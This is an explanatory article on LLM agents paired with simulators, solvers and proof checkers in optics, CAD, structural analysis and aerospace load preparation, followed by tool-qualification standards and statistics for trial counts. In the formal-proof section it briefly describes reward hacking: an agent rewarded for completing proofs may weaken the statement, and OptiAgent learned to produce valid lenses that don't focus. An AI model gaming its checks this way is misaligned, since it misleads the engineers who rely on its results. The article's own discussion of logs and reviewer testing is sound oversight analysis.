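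Suppose the chosen lens has a focal length of 50 mm. The agent calls a tool that multiplies every radius, thickness and diameter by 40.31/50 ≈ 0.81, which brings the focal length to 40.31 mm and keeps the proportions. A quick approximate calculation rejects any design whose focal length is still more than 2% off target. The rest go to Zemax OpticStudio, a commercial program that traces rays through every surface and returns the focal length, F-number and spot radius.

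The model then has to work out why the spot is too large. One cause is a strongly curved surface, which focuses light from the lens's edge at a different point from light near its centre. The agent can split that element in two. A surface of radius R in glass of refractive index n has a power of (n − 1)/R, so with n = 1.5 and R = 20 mm the power is 0.025 per mm. Two surfaces with R = 40 mm have the same total power, but each bends the light less. Zemax refines the new dimensions, and the agent reads the results and repeats the process, for up to 25 steps.

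The simulator calculates where each ray lands, so the language model doesn't have to. It uses the laws of refraction, the indices in the glass catalogue and the exact dimensions. The check also needs the limits in the specification and some workshop knowledge that a customer would be unlikely to include in a request. For example, the optimiser often made the glass far too thin when nothing prevented it, so the researchers fixed the central thickness during that step and added a heavy penalty for glass thinner than 2 mm.

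### Stored lenses and stored rules

Before the test, a second agent gave LensDesigner increasingly difficult practice tasks. Software logged each action and how it changed the focal length and spot size, and a language model turned the logs into short design rules. The rules also covered failures, so if swapping one glass for another ruined a design, the rule was to avoid that swap.

The language model has instructions to leave out textbook advice, and a program drops rules that closely resemble stored ones, unless they involve extreme values. These filters mostly test whether a rule is new, so an engineer would still want to check whether it is true. On later tasks, the agent sees the names of the rules and loads the full text of those it selects.

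The benchmark has 120 tasks, and a design succeeds if its spot radius is below the task's target. The published percentages are consistent with a split of 24 easy, 66 medium and 30 hard tasks, and the totals in the last column are calculated from that split.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensNet (finds a stored lens and scales it) | 50.0% | 39.3% | 30.0% | 39% |
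| QGSO (evolutionary search) | 25.0% | 22.7% | 13.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 16.6% | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 37.5% | 36.3% | 26.7% | 34% |
| LensDesigner with Qwen3-32B | 75.0% | 75.8% | 70.0% | 74% |
| LensDesigner with Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 83% |

Not all of that large gain comes from feedback. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5, the full system solved about 84 tasks. It solved about 66 without the tools for changing a lens, and about 40 without the library of lenses, even though it still had the simulator and the tools. Gemini 3 Flash solved 41 without the simulator or the tools, so feedback may add little when the starting point is bad, though this comparison is rough because the models differ.

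The system completed only about six fewer tasks without the stored rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did slightly better without them on the medium tasks, although the paper reports a notable drop there.

### Rewards in a fixed order

OptiAgent uses the simulator during training instead. Geng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIAGENT*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 711 complete design tasks and 124 tasks with missing values to fill in. The model writes 16 answers to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The score for a complete design is

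R = F × S × (P + G × Q)

F is 1 if software can read the design and 0 if not. S is 1 if the design has an object, an image and an aperture stop between them, a radius, thickness and material for each surface, and a positive air gap in front of the image. P scores the focal length and the focus:

P = 0.6 × (0.7e^(−ε/0.02) + 0.3e^(−ε/0.10)) + 0.4e^(−y)

Here ε is the relative error in focal length, and y is the distance in millimetres from the axis to where a test ray lands. Q = e^(−σ/γ) scores the largest spot radius σ, where γ is 1% of the focal length or 0.05 mm, whichever is larger. The gate G is 1 only if ε is below 5% and y is below 0.1 mm, so a design gets no credit for spot size until it meets both limits.

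For a 50 mm lens, the formula gives:

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Focal length 51 mm, y = 0.05 mm, spot radius 0.035 mm | 0.68 + 0.93 = 1.61 |
| Focal length 54 mm, same y and spot | 0.47 |
| Correct focal length and focus, but no air gap before the image | 0 |

The order in which the rewards were introduced mattered a great deal. When Geng and colleagues rewarded spot size from the start, training broke down and the model produced no valid designs. When they left spot size out altogether, 95.3% of designs were valid and the focal length was within 2% of the target on average, but the lenses were useless because their average spot radius was 1.4 mm even after Zemax had refined them.

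The test had 80 tasks, with ten designs for each. The general models received example designs to imitate.

| Model | Valid designs | Average focal length error | Average spot radius after Zemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 56.9% | 42.1% | 0.758 mm |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 37.2% | 0.250 mm |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 54.7% | 0.127 mm |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8% | 35.3% | 0.155 mm |
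| OptiAgent | 90.1% | 1.0% | 0.041 mm |

The OptiAgent paper reports a success rate above 95% in its text but 90.1% in its table. A lens counts as "valid" if it is physically possible and the software can read it, so the rate isn't comparable with LensDesigner's 83%. The focal length results are more impressive. Current general models would probably do better than the ones tested. Geng and colleagues left out evolutionary search because it takes days per lens.

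The training score also misses one kind of blur. Its ray equations are paraxial, which means they assume that rays stay close to the axis and at small angles to it. Under that assumption, a lens in focus brings all the light from a point back to a point, so blur can come only from a focusing error. Real lenses also blur because rays far from the axis bend differently. If the program uses the equations that Geng and colleagues print, this blur can be detected only in Zemax, after training is over. They also write that a lens with no thickness at its edge can't be made and that the structure check covers such limits, but the rules they list don't mention edge thickness.

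### Sharp, but in the wrong place

Every example task printed in *LENSDESIGNER* limits distortion to 5%, but the benchmark never checks distortion. Distortion puts a point of the image at the wrong distance from the centre, which makes straight lines look bent.

In the 40.31 mm lens, a point at the edge of the view should land 40.31 × tan 15° = 10.80 mm from the centre, and the specification allows 10.26 to 11.34 mm. Suppose three rays from that point pass through each of two lenses:

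first lens: 10.79, 10.80 and 10.81 mm, spot radius 0.008 mm

second lens: 9.93, 9.94 and 9.95 mm, spot radius 0.008 mm

The second lens has 8% distortion and breaks the specification, but both lenses pass because the spot radius measures scatter around the spot's own centre, which doesn't change when the whole spot moves. More rounds wouldn't help, because the optimiser's published targets also leave out distortion and nothing in the loop reacts to it. Distortion is hardest to control in wide-angle lenses, and the benchmark includes views of up to 180°, so some of the successes on hard tasks may be lenses that the customer would reject. Adding one line to the check to test distortion would catch them.

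Neither lens study reports a test of manufacturing tolerances. Both simulate a lens made exactly to its specified dimensions. A tolerance test would vary the radii, thicknesses and positions at random within the workshop's limits and count how many lenses still formed a sharp image.

One of the hard tasks, a 41.15 mm lens at F/2.0 with a spot radius below 0.038 mm, shows why an engineer would want that test. If manufacturing errors changed the focal length by 1%, the focus would move 0.41 mm, and each point would become a disc 0.41/2.0 ≈ 0.21 mm across. Its RMS radius would be 0.073 mm, nearly twice the limit, even if the nominal design were perfect. A 0.1% change would give a radius of 0.007 mm. Refocusing the finished lens would remove this blur, but not the blur from a tilted or off-centre element. Two designs with equal nominal spots can differ a lot in how sensitive they are to such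 errors, and nothing in either system favours the less sensitive one.

### Mechanical parts

LLMForge applies a similar loop to simple parts, as de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà describe in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026). They gave seven open-weight models written descriptions of 97 plates, boxes, cylinders and L-brackets. The model writes the dimensions and features in a fixed format, and an ordinary program builds the solid. Four checks follow:

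- Format: are all the required fields there, with the right types?
- Mesh: can the program build the part?
- Features: do the holes, main dimensions and surface treatments match a reference?
- Appearance: does a rendered image have the right proportions, visible holes and enough material around them?

The model received the results and tried again, for up to four rounds in total, and the software kept the version with the best combined score. In a second series, a vision model also commented on the images.

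In the first series, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B all scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1, and the program could build 96 of each model's 97 parts. It could build 69% of GLM-4.5's parts, 49% of MiniMax-M2.1's and 27% of INTELLECT-3's. In the second series, the top four models scored above 0.97 on format and mesh but only about 0.88 on features.

With numerical feedback alone, the top four models usually did best on their first revision and then got worse. With the vision model's comments, DeepSeek and Qwen3 mostly did best on the second or third. The richer feedback may have helped, but some of the later gain could come from higher ratings instead of better parts, because the vision model's rating made up a fifth of the score in that series.

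INTELLECT-3 had the worst overall score, but its average rating from the vision model rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, higher than any other model's. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that its parts looked right but failed as geometry. Alternatively, the rating may cover only the minority of parts that built, because the vision model needs an image and a part that doesn't build has none.

Parts of the scoring are wrong in ways that no model can fix. One appearance measure is the fraction of the bounding rectangle that a part fills when seen from above. A perfect upright cylinder fills only π/4, or 79%, which lowers its overall score by about 0.026 in the first series. The top four models scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on cylinders than on plates and brackets. De Curtò and colleagues attribute this gap to missing hole features and a cautious vision model, but the formula could account for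 a good part of it.

The revision instructions also tell the model to add a fillet (a rounded edge) of 5–10% of the shorter main dimension if the part has none. One of the tasks is a simple 100 × 80 × 5 mm plate. If 80 mm counts as the shorter main dimension, a model that follows the instructions will add an unrequested fillet of 4 to 8 mm. De Curtò and colleagues leave tolerances to future work.

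### A precise answer to the wrong problem

*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) automates finite element analysis from a drawing and a short description. One group of agents records the geometry, materials, loads and boundary conditions (how supports hold the part) in a fixed format. Another group writes and runs a script for Abaqus, a commercial analysis program. It repairs the script up to three times, using the error log and notes on earlier failures.

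Before anything runs, an agent checks that the record's format is complete, that the supports stop the structure from moving freely, that the values are plausible, and that every dimension on the drawing appears in the record.

Every script ran to completion and produced a results file, but the system was less reliable at reading the drawing. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.90 for a valid format, 0.82 for the positions of points, 0.65 for the connections between them and 0.60 for boundary conditions. The best general model scored 0.54 on boundary conditions, a difference that means little because the benchmark has only 15 cases. The gap between the perfect execution rate and the system's 0.60 on boundary conditions is too large to dismiss.

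Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures of the general models. In 45% of them, the script described the structure but never started the analysis or waited for it to finish. In 30% it called functions that don't exist, and in 25% it tried to delete a protected object and crashed Abaqus. An engineer would notice all of these failures. They were identified from error logs, which don't record mistakes such as a support in the wrong place.

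Take a steel bar 200 mm long, 20 mm wide and 10 mm deep that rests on a support at each end and carries 100 N in the middle. With a stiffness E of 200,000 N/mm² and a second moment of area I of 1,667 mm⁴, it sags by

FL³ / 48EI = 0.050 mm

If the model records both ends as clamped, the 48 becomes 192 and the calculated sag is 0.0125 mm. With a limit of 0.020 mm, a bar that sags two and a half times the limit passes. Someone has to check how the real bar is supported, because a finer mesh would only bring the result closer to 0.0125 mm, and the four checks probably wouldn't catch the error either. A clamped bar is stable, its values are plausible and its dimensions match the drawing.

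### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is the strictest external check available because it covers every case its statement includes, while a simulation covers one design under one set of conditions. The claim and each step of the argument are written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. A language model can safely write such a proof because the program rejects steps that are merely plausible.

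*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They show that, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB, which are too many for ordinary testing to cover.

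A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. A tolerance-stack program that used root-sum-square when the worst-case method was required could be proved never to crash. Wayne's *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), an essay on another formal language, points out that a property has to be specified before it can be verified.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a formal verification company, give an example of a mistranslated statement. A model had to translate a false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it should be 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement is vacuously true and has a valid proof, even though the original claim is false. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, much as OptiAgent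 learned to make valid lenses that didn't focus.

The parts of a program that a proof covers can be very reliable. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) cites a test that ran one proven program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. The two bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered.

An engineer could prove the bearing housing's tolerance stack in the same way. The theorem would be that the gap is within its limits whenever the housing, bearing and spacer are all within their tolerances. This is easy to prove, and it is still true in the hot machine, but it doesn't apply there because the warm housing is no longer within its tolerance, so the gap can grow too large.

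The engineer could add thermal expansion to the theorem, but the proof would then depend on expansion coefficients and a running temperature that somebody has to measure. A formal model can describe a processor very closely because chip designers build the processor to follow a written instruction set, but no such document defines how aluminium and glass behave. The housing may also flex under load or wear in ways that nobody wrote down. To validate the design, someone has to run the machine until it is warm and measure the gap.

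## What happens when verified tools do every calculation

Aerospace companies already have verified tools that they trust for strength calculations. A tool is verified when engineers have checked its results for a stated use and control which version runs. DUCTILE, the method that Pradas Gómez and colleagues published in the *Journal of Mechanical Design* in 2026, leaves the calculations to such tools. The language model reads the company's written procedure, inspects the incoming files and writes code that converts the data into a form the tools accept, but it doesn't propose designs.

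### What the method requires

The first of the paper's 12 requirements is that engineers and auditors must be able to read the agent's prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files. Pradas Gómez and colleagues therefore reject commercial agents that a company can't adapt itself. They also see little use for this work in the assistants inside simulation programs such as Ansys and Comsol, because those assistants can't access a company's procedures or in-house tools. They recommend that each company build its own small agent. Even then, engineers can't inspect everything, because the model used in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, is closed.

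Engineers must be able to use the fixed and logged versions of the model, prompts and tools to find out why two runs differ. For a model on a supplier's server, this standard is more realistic than requiring every run to be identical.

A log records every tool call, including the values the agent passed, the tool's output and error messages, and the time. It also holds a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. The agent's scripts stay in the same folder as the inputs and outputs, and engineers must be able to read and run the scripts without the agent.

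The agent may choose which tools to run and in what order, but engineers make the engineering judgements, review its plan and sign off on its output. If anyone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the written procedure, the company has to repeat its tests before using the system again. Suppliers retire old model versions, so the company would have to re-test from time to time even if it changed nothing itself.

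### A new set of engine loads

GKN Aerospace makes the turbine rear structure, part of the frame at the back of a jet engine. The engine's manufacturer calculates the loads for the whole engine and sends them to GKN, which checks that its part is strong enough. In the test case, a neighbouring component had changed, so GKN needed to repeat the check with new loads. The part's shape, the mesh and the analysis method stayed the same.

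The new delivery differed from the previous one in three ways. Separately, the manufacturer asked for all the Fx forces, those along the x axis, to be multiplied by 1.04 as a correction.

| What changed | Previous analysis | New analysis | Effect on a fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | JSON | YAML | Needs new code to read the file |
| Units | SI | Imperial | Wrong result with no error message |
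| Names of the points where loads apply | Port and starboard | Right and left | Simulation fails later |
| Correction | None | Fx × 1.04 | Wrong result with no error message |

Two GKN engineers used the agent to help with the first step, preparing the loads. The first engineer had used agents before and delegated the whole job. The agent read the task description and the procedure, found all four changes, and proposed a seven-step plan. After the engineer approved it, the agent wrote and ran a script that produced six load files, a summary and a comparison with the previous analysis. The engineer inspected the script and the files and accepted them.

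The second engineer was new to agents and asked for one step at a time, checking each result before requesting the next. This engineer learned how the tool worked and ended up with the same load files, summary and comparison.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues then ran the agent ten times without an engineer, on a longer task that also included building and solving the finite element model. The connection to the Ansys server was a mock-up, so these runs mainly tested whether the agent prepared and submitted the job correctly. To pass, the agent had to handle all four changes and produce the correct load values. A GKN expert defined the correct answers and read the full log of every run. All ten runs passed, which is encouraging, but they covered only one scenario.

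An earlier version of the paper, which Pradas Gómez and colleagues released in March 2026, describes a different way of scoring ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each script handled the four changes, and a program compared the final load values with the first engineer's output, which an expert had already checked. A run had to pass both tests, and all ten did. The model's verdicts matched the expert's every time in both versions, but this is little evidence of how well the model judges, because there were no bad runs and a judge that approved everything would have matched too.

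In a further test, the agent's new instructions were to stop and alert the engineer if the inputs didn't match the procedure. It did so in all ten runs, before calling the loads tool. The same agent can therefore adapt to a change or stop for approval, depending on its instructions. A company might let it convert file formats by itself but make it stop for anything that alters a force.

The perfect scores apply only to the final version of the system. During development, some tools were invisible to the model, and a wrong tool description led it to fetch the wrong document. Two company documents gave conflicting settings for the server. The model also hallucinated, built on its own mistakes and missed facts in long inputs. The researchers dealt with these last three problems by moving from Anthropic's Haiku model to the larger Sonnet and then to the still larger Opus.

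### A correct calculation with the wrong loads

The verified tools don't do every calculation, because the agent writes a new script for each job. In this case the script had to convert the units and apply the factor of 1.04. The computer multiplies correctly, but nobody has verified the script the model wrote, which determines which numbers to multiply and when. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a system with the same weakness. An ordinary program produces every reported failure probability by running code that a model wrote.

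Suppose the delivery contains an Fx of 10,000 pounds-force. One pound-force is about 4.448 newtons, so the solver should receive 10,000 × 4.448 × 1.04, or about 46,260 N. The table shows what it would receive if the script made various mistakes. The last two columns give each force in the solver's input divided by the same force in the delivery.

| Script | Fx in solver | Fx ratio | Fy and Fz ratio |
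|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 46,260 N | 4.626 | 4.448 |
| Leaves out the factor | 44,480 N | 4.448 | 4.448 |
| Applies the factor twice | 48,110 N | 4.811 | 4.448 |
| Applies the factor to every force | 46,260 N | 4.626 | 4.626 |
| Leaves out the unit conversion | 10,400 N | 1.040 | 1.000 |

The solver would accept all five inputs. Suppose the stress at one point is proportional to Fx alone, the limit is 500 MPa, and the correct loads give 510 MPa. Without the 1.04 factor, the solver returns 510/1.04 ≈ 490 MPa, and the part passes a check it should fail. The 490 MPa is correct for the loads in the file, so rerunning the solver or using a different verified one would give the same result.

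A script can also apply the right factor at the wrong point. GKN's procedure keeps only the most severe load cases, six in this analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that it ranks the cases by total force. Case A has 100 kN along x, and case B has 60 kN along x and 82 kN along y.

without the factor: A = 100 kN, B = √(60² + 82²) ≈ 101.6 kN

with the factor: A = 104 kN, B = √(62.4² + 82²) ≈ 103.0 kN

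Load case A should go forward if only one of the two can. A script that picked the load case before multiplying the forces would correct them accurately but send B to the solver instead of A.

The agent's comparison with the previous analysis would probably expose a missing unit conversion, because the forces would look more than four times too small. It probably wouldn't expose a missing 4%, because the engineers expect new loads to differ from the old ones, and a 4% difference would look normal.

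### Finding the mistake in the logs

A reviewer could find a missing factor from the log of a faulty run. They could check whether the agent opened the document containing the instruction, then search the script for 1.04 to see which forces it multiplies and whether this happens before the selection. The checksums would show whether the solver received the file the script produced.

A quicker check is to have a short program calculate the ratios in the table for every point and load case. Any Fx ratio other than 4.626 would reveal a mistake. Someone would have to take the 1.04 directly from the manufacturer's instruction, because an agent that had missed the instruction would check for 4.448 and approve the wrong file. The ratios also wouldn't show whether the script had selected the wrong load cases. To catch that, an engineer could process the loads by a second method and compare the results,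 which the March version of the paper recommends as one of several layers of checking.

A log of successful tool calls does not prove that an agent analyzed the right design. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which an agent has to widen the channels in a battery cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 mm. The CAD program may report that it saved the file when the width is still 1.5 mm, or the solver may use a mesh of the old plate and produce a well-formatted report on the wrong part. They propose that software read the width back from the saved file and confirm which geometry the mesh came from. They have built and tested only parts of this system.

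A log cannot reveal an instruction that the agent never received. At GKN, the factor of 1.04 was in the task description. If the manufacturer had instead sent it in an email that nobody forwarded, the agent would have followed its documents correctly. The log would have shown nothing wrong, and only someone who knew about the email could have caught the mistake.

### How often the solver gets the wrong problem

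The GKN study can't show how often such errors happen, since every final run was correct. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same division of labour on a larger scale, in structural engineering. Nine language models read written requests to analyse frames, beams and trusses. An agent built a computer model of each structure, and a conventional solver calculated the forces and displacements. Each language model tried each of the 50 requests three times, for a total of 1,350 attempts.

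The researchers ran the whole test twice. In one run, the agent had only general guidance about structures. In the other, it could choose specialised guidance for each type of structure, and there were more checks along the way.

| Stage reached | General guidance | Specialised guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent built a structural model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Solver ran and returned results | 63.4% | 92.3% |
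| Structural model matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Solver's results matched too | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Passed every check | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With general guidance, the solver ran in 856 attempts, but only 337 structural models matched the reference, so at least 61% of the completed analyses used a model that didn't match. With specialised guidance, at least 9% did. When the structural model matched, the solver's results also matched in 98% to 99% of cases. Nearly all the errors came before the calculation, in the language model's part of the work.

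The mismatch rates may be too high, because the test can reject a valid structural model that divides a beam differently from the reference. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the gain doesn't show which change helped. The same team built the system and the test. Still, the gap between 25% and 84% is good evidence that guidance and checks matter a lot, even when the solver is the same.

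The models were also somewhat inconsistent when they repeated a request. With specialised guidance, only 67% of the combinations of model and request passed all three times. The best model, GLM-5.2, passed 97% of its attempts and passed 92% of the requests all three times. In a separate set of tasks, six combinations of models worked from images or CAD drawings, and only 53% of their attempts passed.

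A check on inputs needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest correction the job requires, and this test's check on loads is too loose for GKN's case. The comparison of structural models allows a 5% difference in loads, so it would accept a load that was 3.8% too low because a factor of 1.04 was missing. The comparison of solver results allows only 1%, so it would catch the error wherever the result depended mainly on that load.

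Solvers make the arithmetic much more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave six models 100 problems that require repeated approximation. When the models answered directly, their average error was between 77% and 126% of the correct value. When they wrote the equation and a starting guess for a conventional solver, the average error fell to between 23% and 30%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the models had to give their direct answers without showing any working.

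An average error of 23% is still far too large for engineering. The solver's precision can't explain it, because the solver stopped only when its error was below 0.0001. Wrong equations and poor starting guesses are more likely causes, although a few very large errors could account for much of the average. One problem asks for the friction factor of a "smooth pipe" but also gives the pipe's roughness. With the roughness included, the standard equation gives about 0.0195. A model that took "smooth" literally and left the roughness out would get 0.0180, and the solver would find either number easily.

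### The work left for the engineer

The agent's main benefit at GKN was handling changes that would have stopped a fixed script or made its results wrong, without anyone altering the verified tools. Both engineers found its actions easy to follow. The project also showed that experienced engineers had been relying on steps missing from the company's written procedures. The team had to add these steps for the agent, and new employees could benefit from them too. The study didn't measure how much time the agent saved, and any saving would have to make up for the time spent on checking, documentation and re-testing.

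Pradas Gómez and colleagues worry about the work left for engineers. They expect agents to take over handling file formats and software, while engineers decide whether the method suits the job and whether the results make physical sense. But engineers develop some of that judgement by doing routine work. The second engineer's session suggests that people can learn while supervising, though one session is weak evidence, and checking every step takes longer than delegating the job.

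They also warn that supervision could become exhausting. They didn't measure fatigue at GKN, and their evidence comes from software development. They cite *The Human-in-the-Loop is Tired* (Summers, 2026), a blog post from the company that makes Pydantic AI, the software used for the ten unsupervised runs. Summers calls programming with language models both useful and destabilising and warns of burnout. The post gives Summers's view of what most developers are experiencing, so it is a reason to study fatigue among engineers but doesn't show how common it is.

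The researchers noticed over-reliance in themselves. They were more tempted to accept a result when a second agent had reviewed it, and they read the reviewer's conclusion before examining the log. If both agents had missed the factor of 1.04, the second approval would have made the mistake harder to find. The two GKN sessions don't show whether an engineer would have caught it, because the agent made no mistakes in either session.

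Pradas Gómez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images because people tend to miss things they rarely see. A company could similarly plant errors in the agent's output. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 jobs a year and the agent leaves out a correction factor in one of them. That single error is too few for the reviewer or the company to tell how good the checking is. If the company removed a factor from ten more scripts and the reviewer found seven of them, it could estimate that roughly three in ten such errors get through. It would also have to restore the ten factors before the loads reached the solver. Nobody has yet tested this with engineering agents.

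## What evidence would justify relying on such a system

Checking takes time and reviewers miss some errors, so a company will want to know when it can use an agent's output without checking it. The aviation, car and industrial control industries dealt with this question for compilers, code generators and test programs long before language models existed, and they set similar standards for it.

### When a tool's output can go unchecked

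Aircraft software normally follows the DO-178C standard. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool can be trusted for a stated job. As a basic rule, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the standards' user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software. A compiler usually needs no qualification, even though it produces the code that runs on the aircraft, because developers test the compiled program anyway.

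The evidence a tool needs depends on the harm an error could do. DO-178C grades software from A, the most critical, to D. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, sets out how this grade and the tool's role determine the tool qualification level (TQL):

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, while also replacing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
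| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14, none of which concerns how its developers built it. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a program that turns diagrams into grade A source code that nobody compares with the diagrams. A language model would also be a TQL-1 tool if it wrote such code and nobody reviewed it. A company that rents a closed model could hardly supply the required evidence of how its developer built it. But if engineers used the model as an extra check and still did all the required checks themselves, it would need no qualification.

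ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, requires companies to judge whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss a safety-related error, and how likely they are to prevent or detect the fault. If it could, a high chance of prevention or detection gives tool confidence level 1, a medium chance level 2 and a low chance level 3. Level 1 tools need no qualification. By this logic, a model that supplies tolerances from memory would be at level 3, because ± 0.030 mm looks as ordinary as ± 0.010 mm. A separate program that compared every tolerance with the current drawing could bring the model down to level 1 for that kind of error.

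IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies tools by what they produce. Ibrahim and Durak explain that a T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates no output in the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss an error but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code. Adding a check afterwards can change a tool's class under ISO 26262, but not under IEC 61508.

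These standards were written for software and electronics, so none of them directly governs the tolerance stack of a bearing housing, but the principle still applies. The company needs little evidence about the model if an engineer looks up every input and redoes the sum, but a lot if nobody does.

DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, requires qualification to show that a tool "provides confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces. This supports comparing AI with people, as Eremenko does with junior engineers, rather than with perfection. But if the company replaces both the junior engineer and the review of that engineer's work, the model has to provide at least as much confidence as the two together.

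### AI in the aircraft and AI in the design office

Engineers can check the files that a model produces for an engine part before anyone makes the part, whereas a model that advises a pilot produces new outputs in flight, when there may be no time to check them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles the two separately. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "AI-based tools" as a separate strand of work from the rules on trustworthy AI in aviation systems.

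EASA's position on tools resembles that of DO-330. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper explains EASA's approach and has no legal force.

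EASA's rules for AI systems are still proposals. It published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers systems that help people or share tasks with them, and sets general standards for assurance, ethics and human factors. Comments closed in March, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal is planned for 2026 and would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

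In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is technical guidance for consultation, so a manufacturer can't yet cite a finished EASA rule for qualifying a language model as a design tool.

The European Commission regulates the models themselves under the AI Act, which is binding law. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). These rules apply mainly to suppliers of general-purpose models, and a supplier's compliance doesn't establish that its model can prepare engine loads correctly. In June the EU Council gave final approval to streamlined rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined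 EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so older timetables for high-risk systems may be out of date.

In the United States, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-330 as one way to qualify tools. The circular isn't mandatory, but a company that chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects. It makes no special provision for language models.

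More specific standards are in development. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI.

### How many passes are enough

A company that can't inspect how a model was built can still test it repeatedly. Suppose that an agent has a fixed chance p of passing a task, and that the trials are independent. The chance of passing k times in a row is pᵏ. To find the lowest plausible p after k passes, set this chance to 5%:

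pᵏ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

This value is the 95% lower bound on p, meaning that a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time if the true p were any lower.

| Passes in a row, no failures | 95% lower bound on the pass probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The GKN agent's ten passes support a pass rate of at least 74%. The true rate may well be much higher, but an agent that failed one run in four would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. If the company will accept only a low failure rate, the number of consecutive passes needed is roughly three divided by that rate, so a tenfold lower rate requires ten times as many trials.

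A good system can also fail such a test. One with a true pass rate of 98% has only a 56% chance of passing all 29 trials. If the system fails once, the company doesn't have to reject it, but must run more trials. One failure in 46 trials supports the same conclusion as none in 29, that the pass rate is at least 90%, provided that the company planned for 46 from the start.

Starting again after each failure undermines the calculation. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing 29 times in a row. If a team changes the prompt and starts a new series after every failure, but the changes make no difference, it has a 38% chance of getting at least one perfect series in ten attempts. The report would therefore have to include the failed series as well as the successful one.

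The trials must also be independent. With a fixed seed and fully deterministic software, 299 runs on the same input amount to one trial. Even with random sampling, repeating one job tests only whether the agent does that job consistently. An agent that always mishandles moments given in pound-inches could pass 299 runs of a job that contains only forces.

### The comparison with material strength

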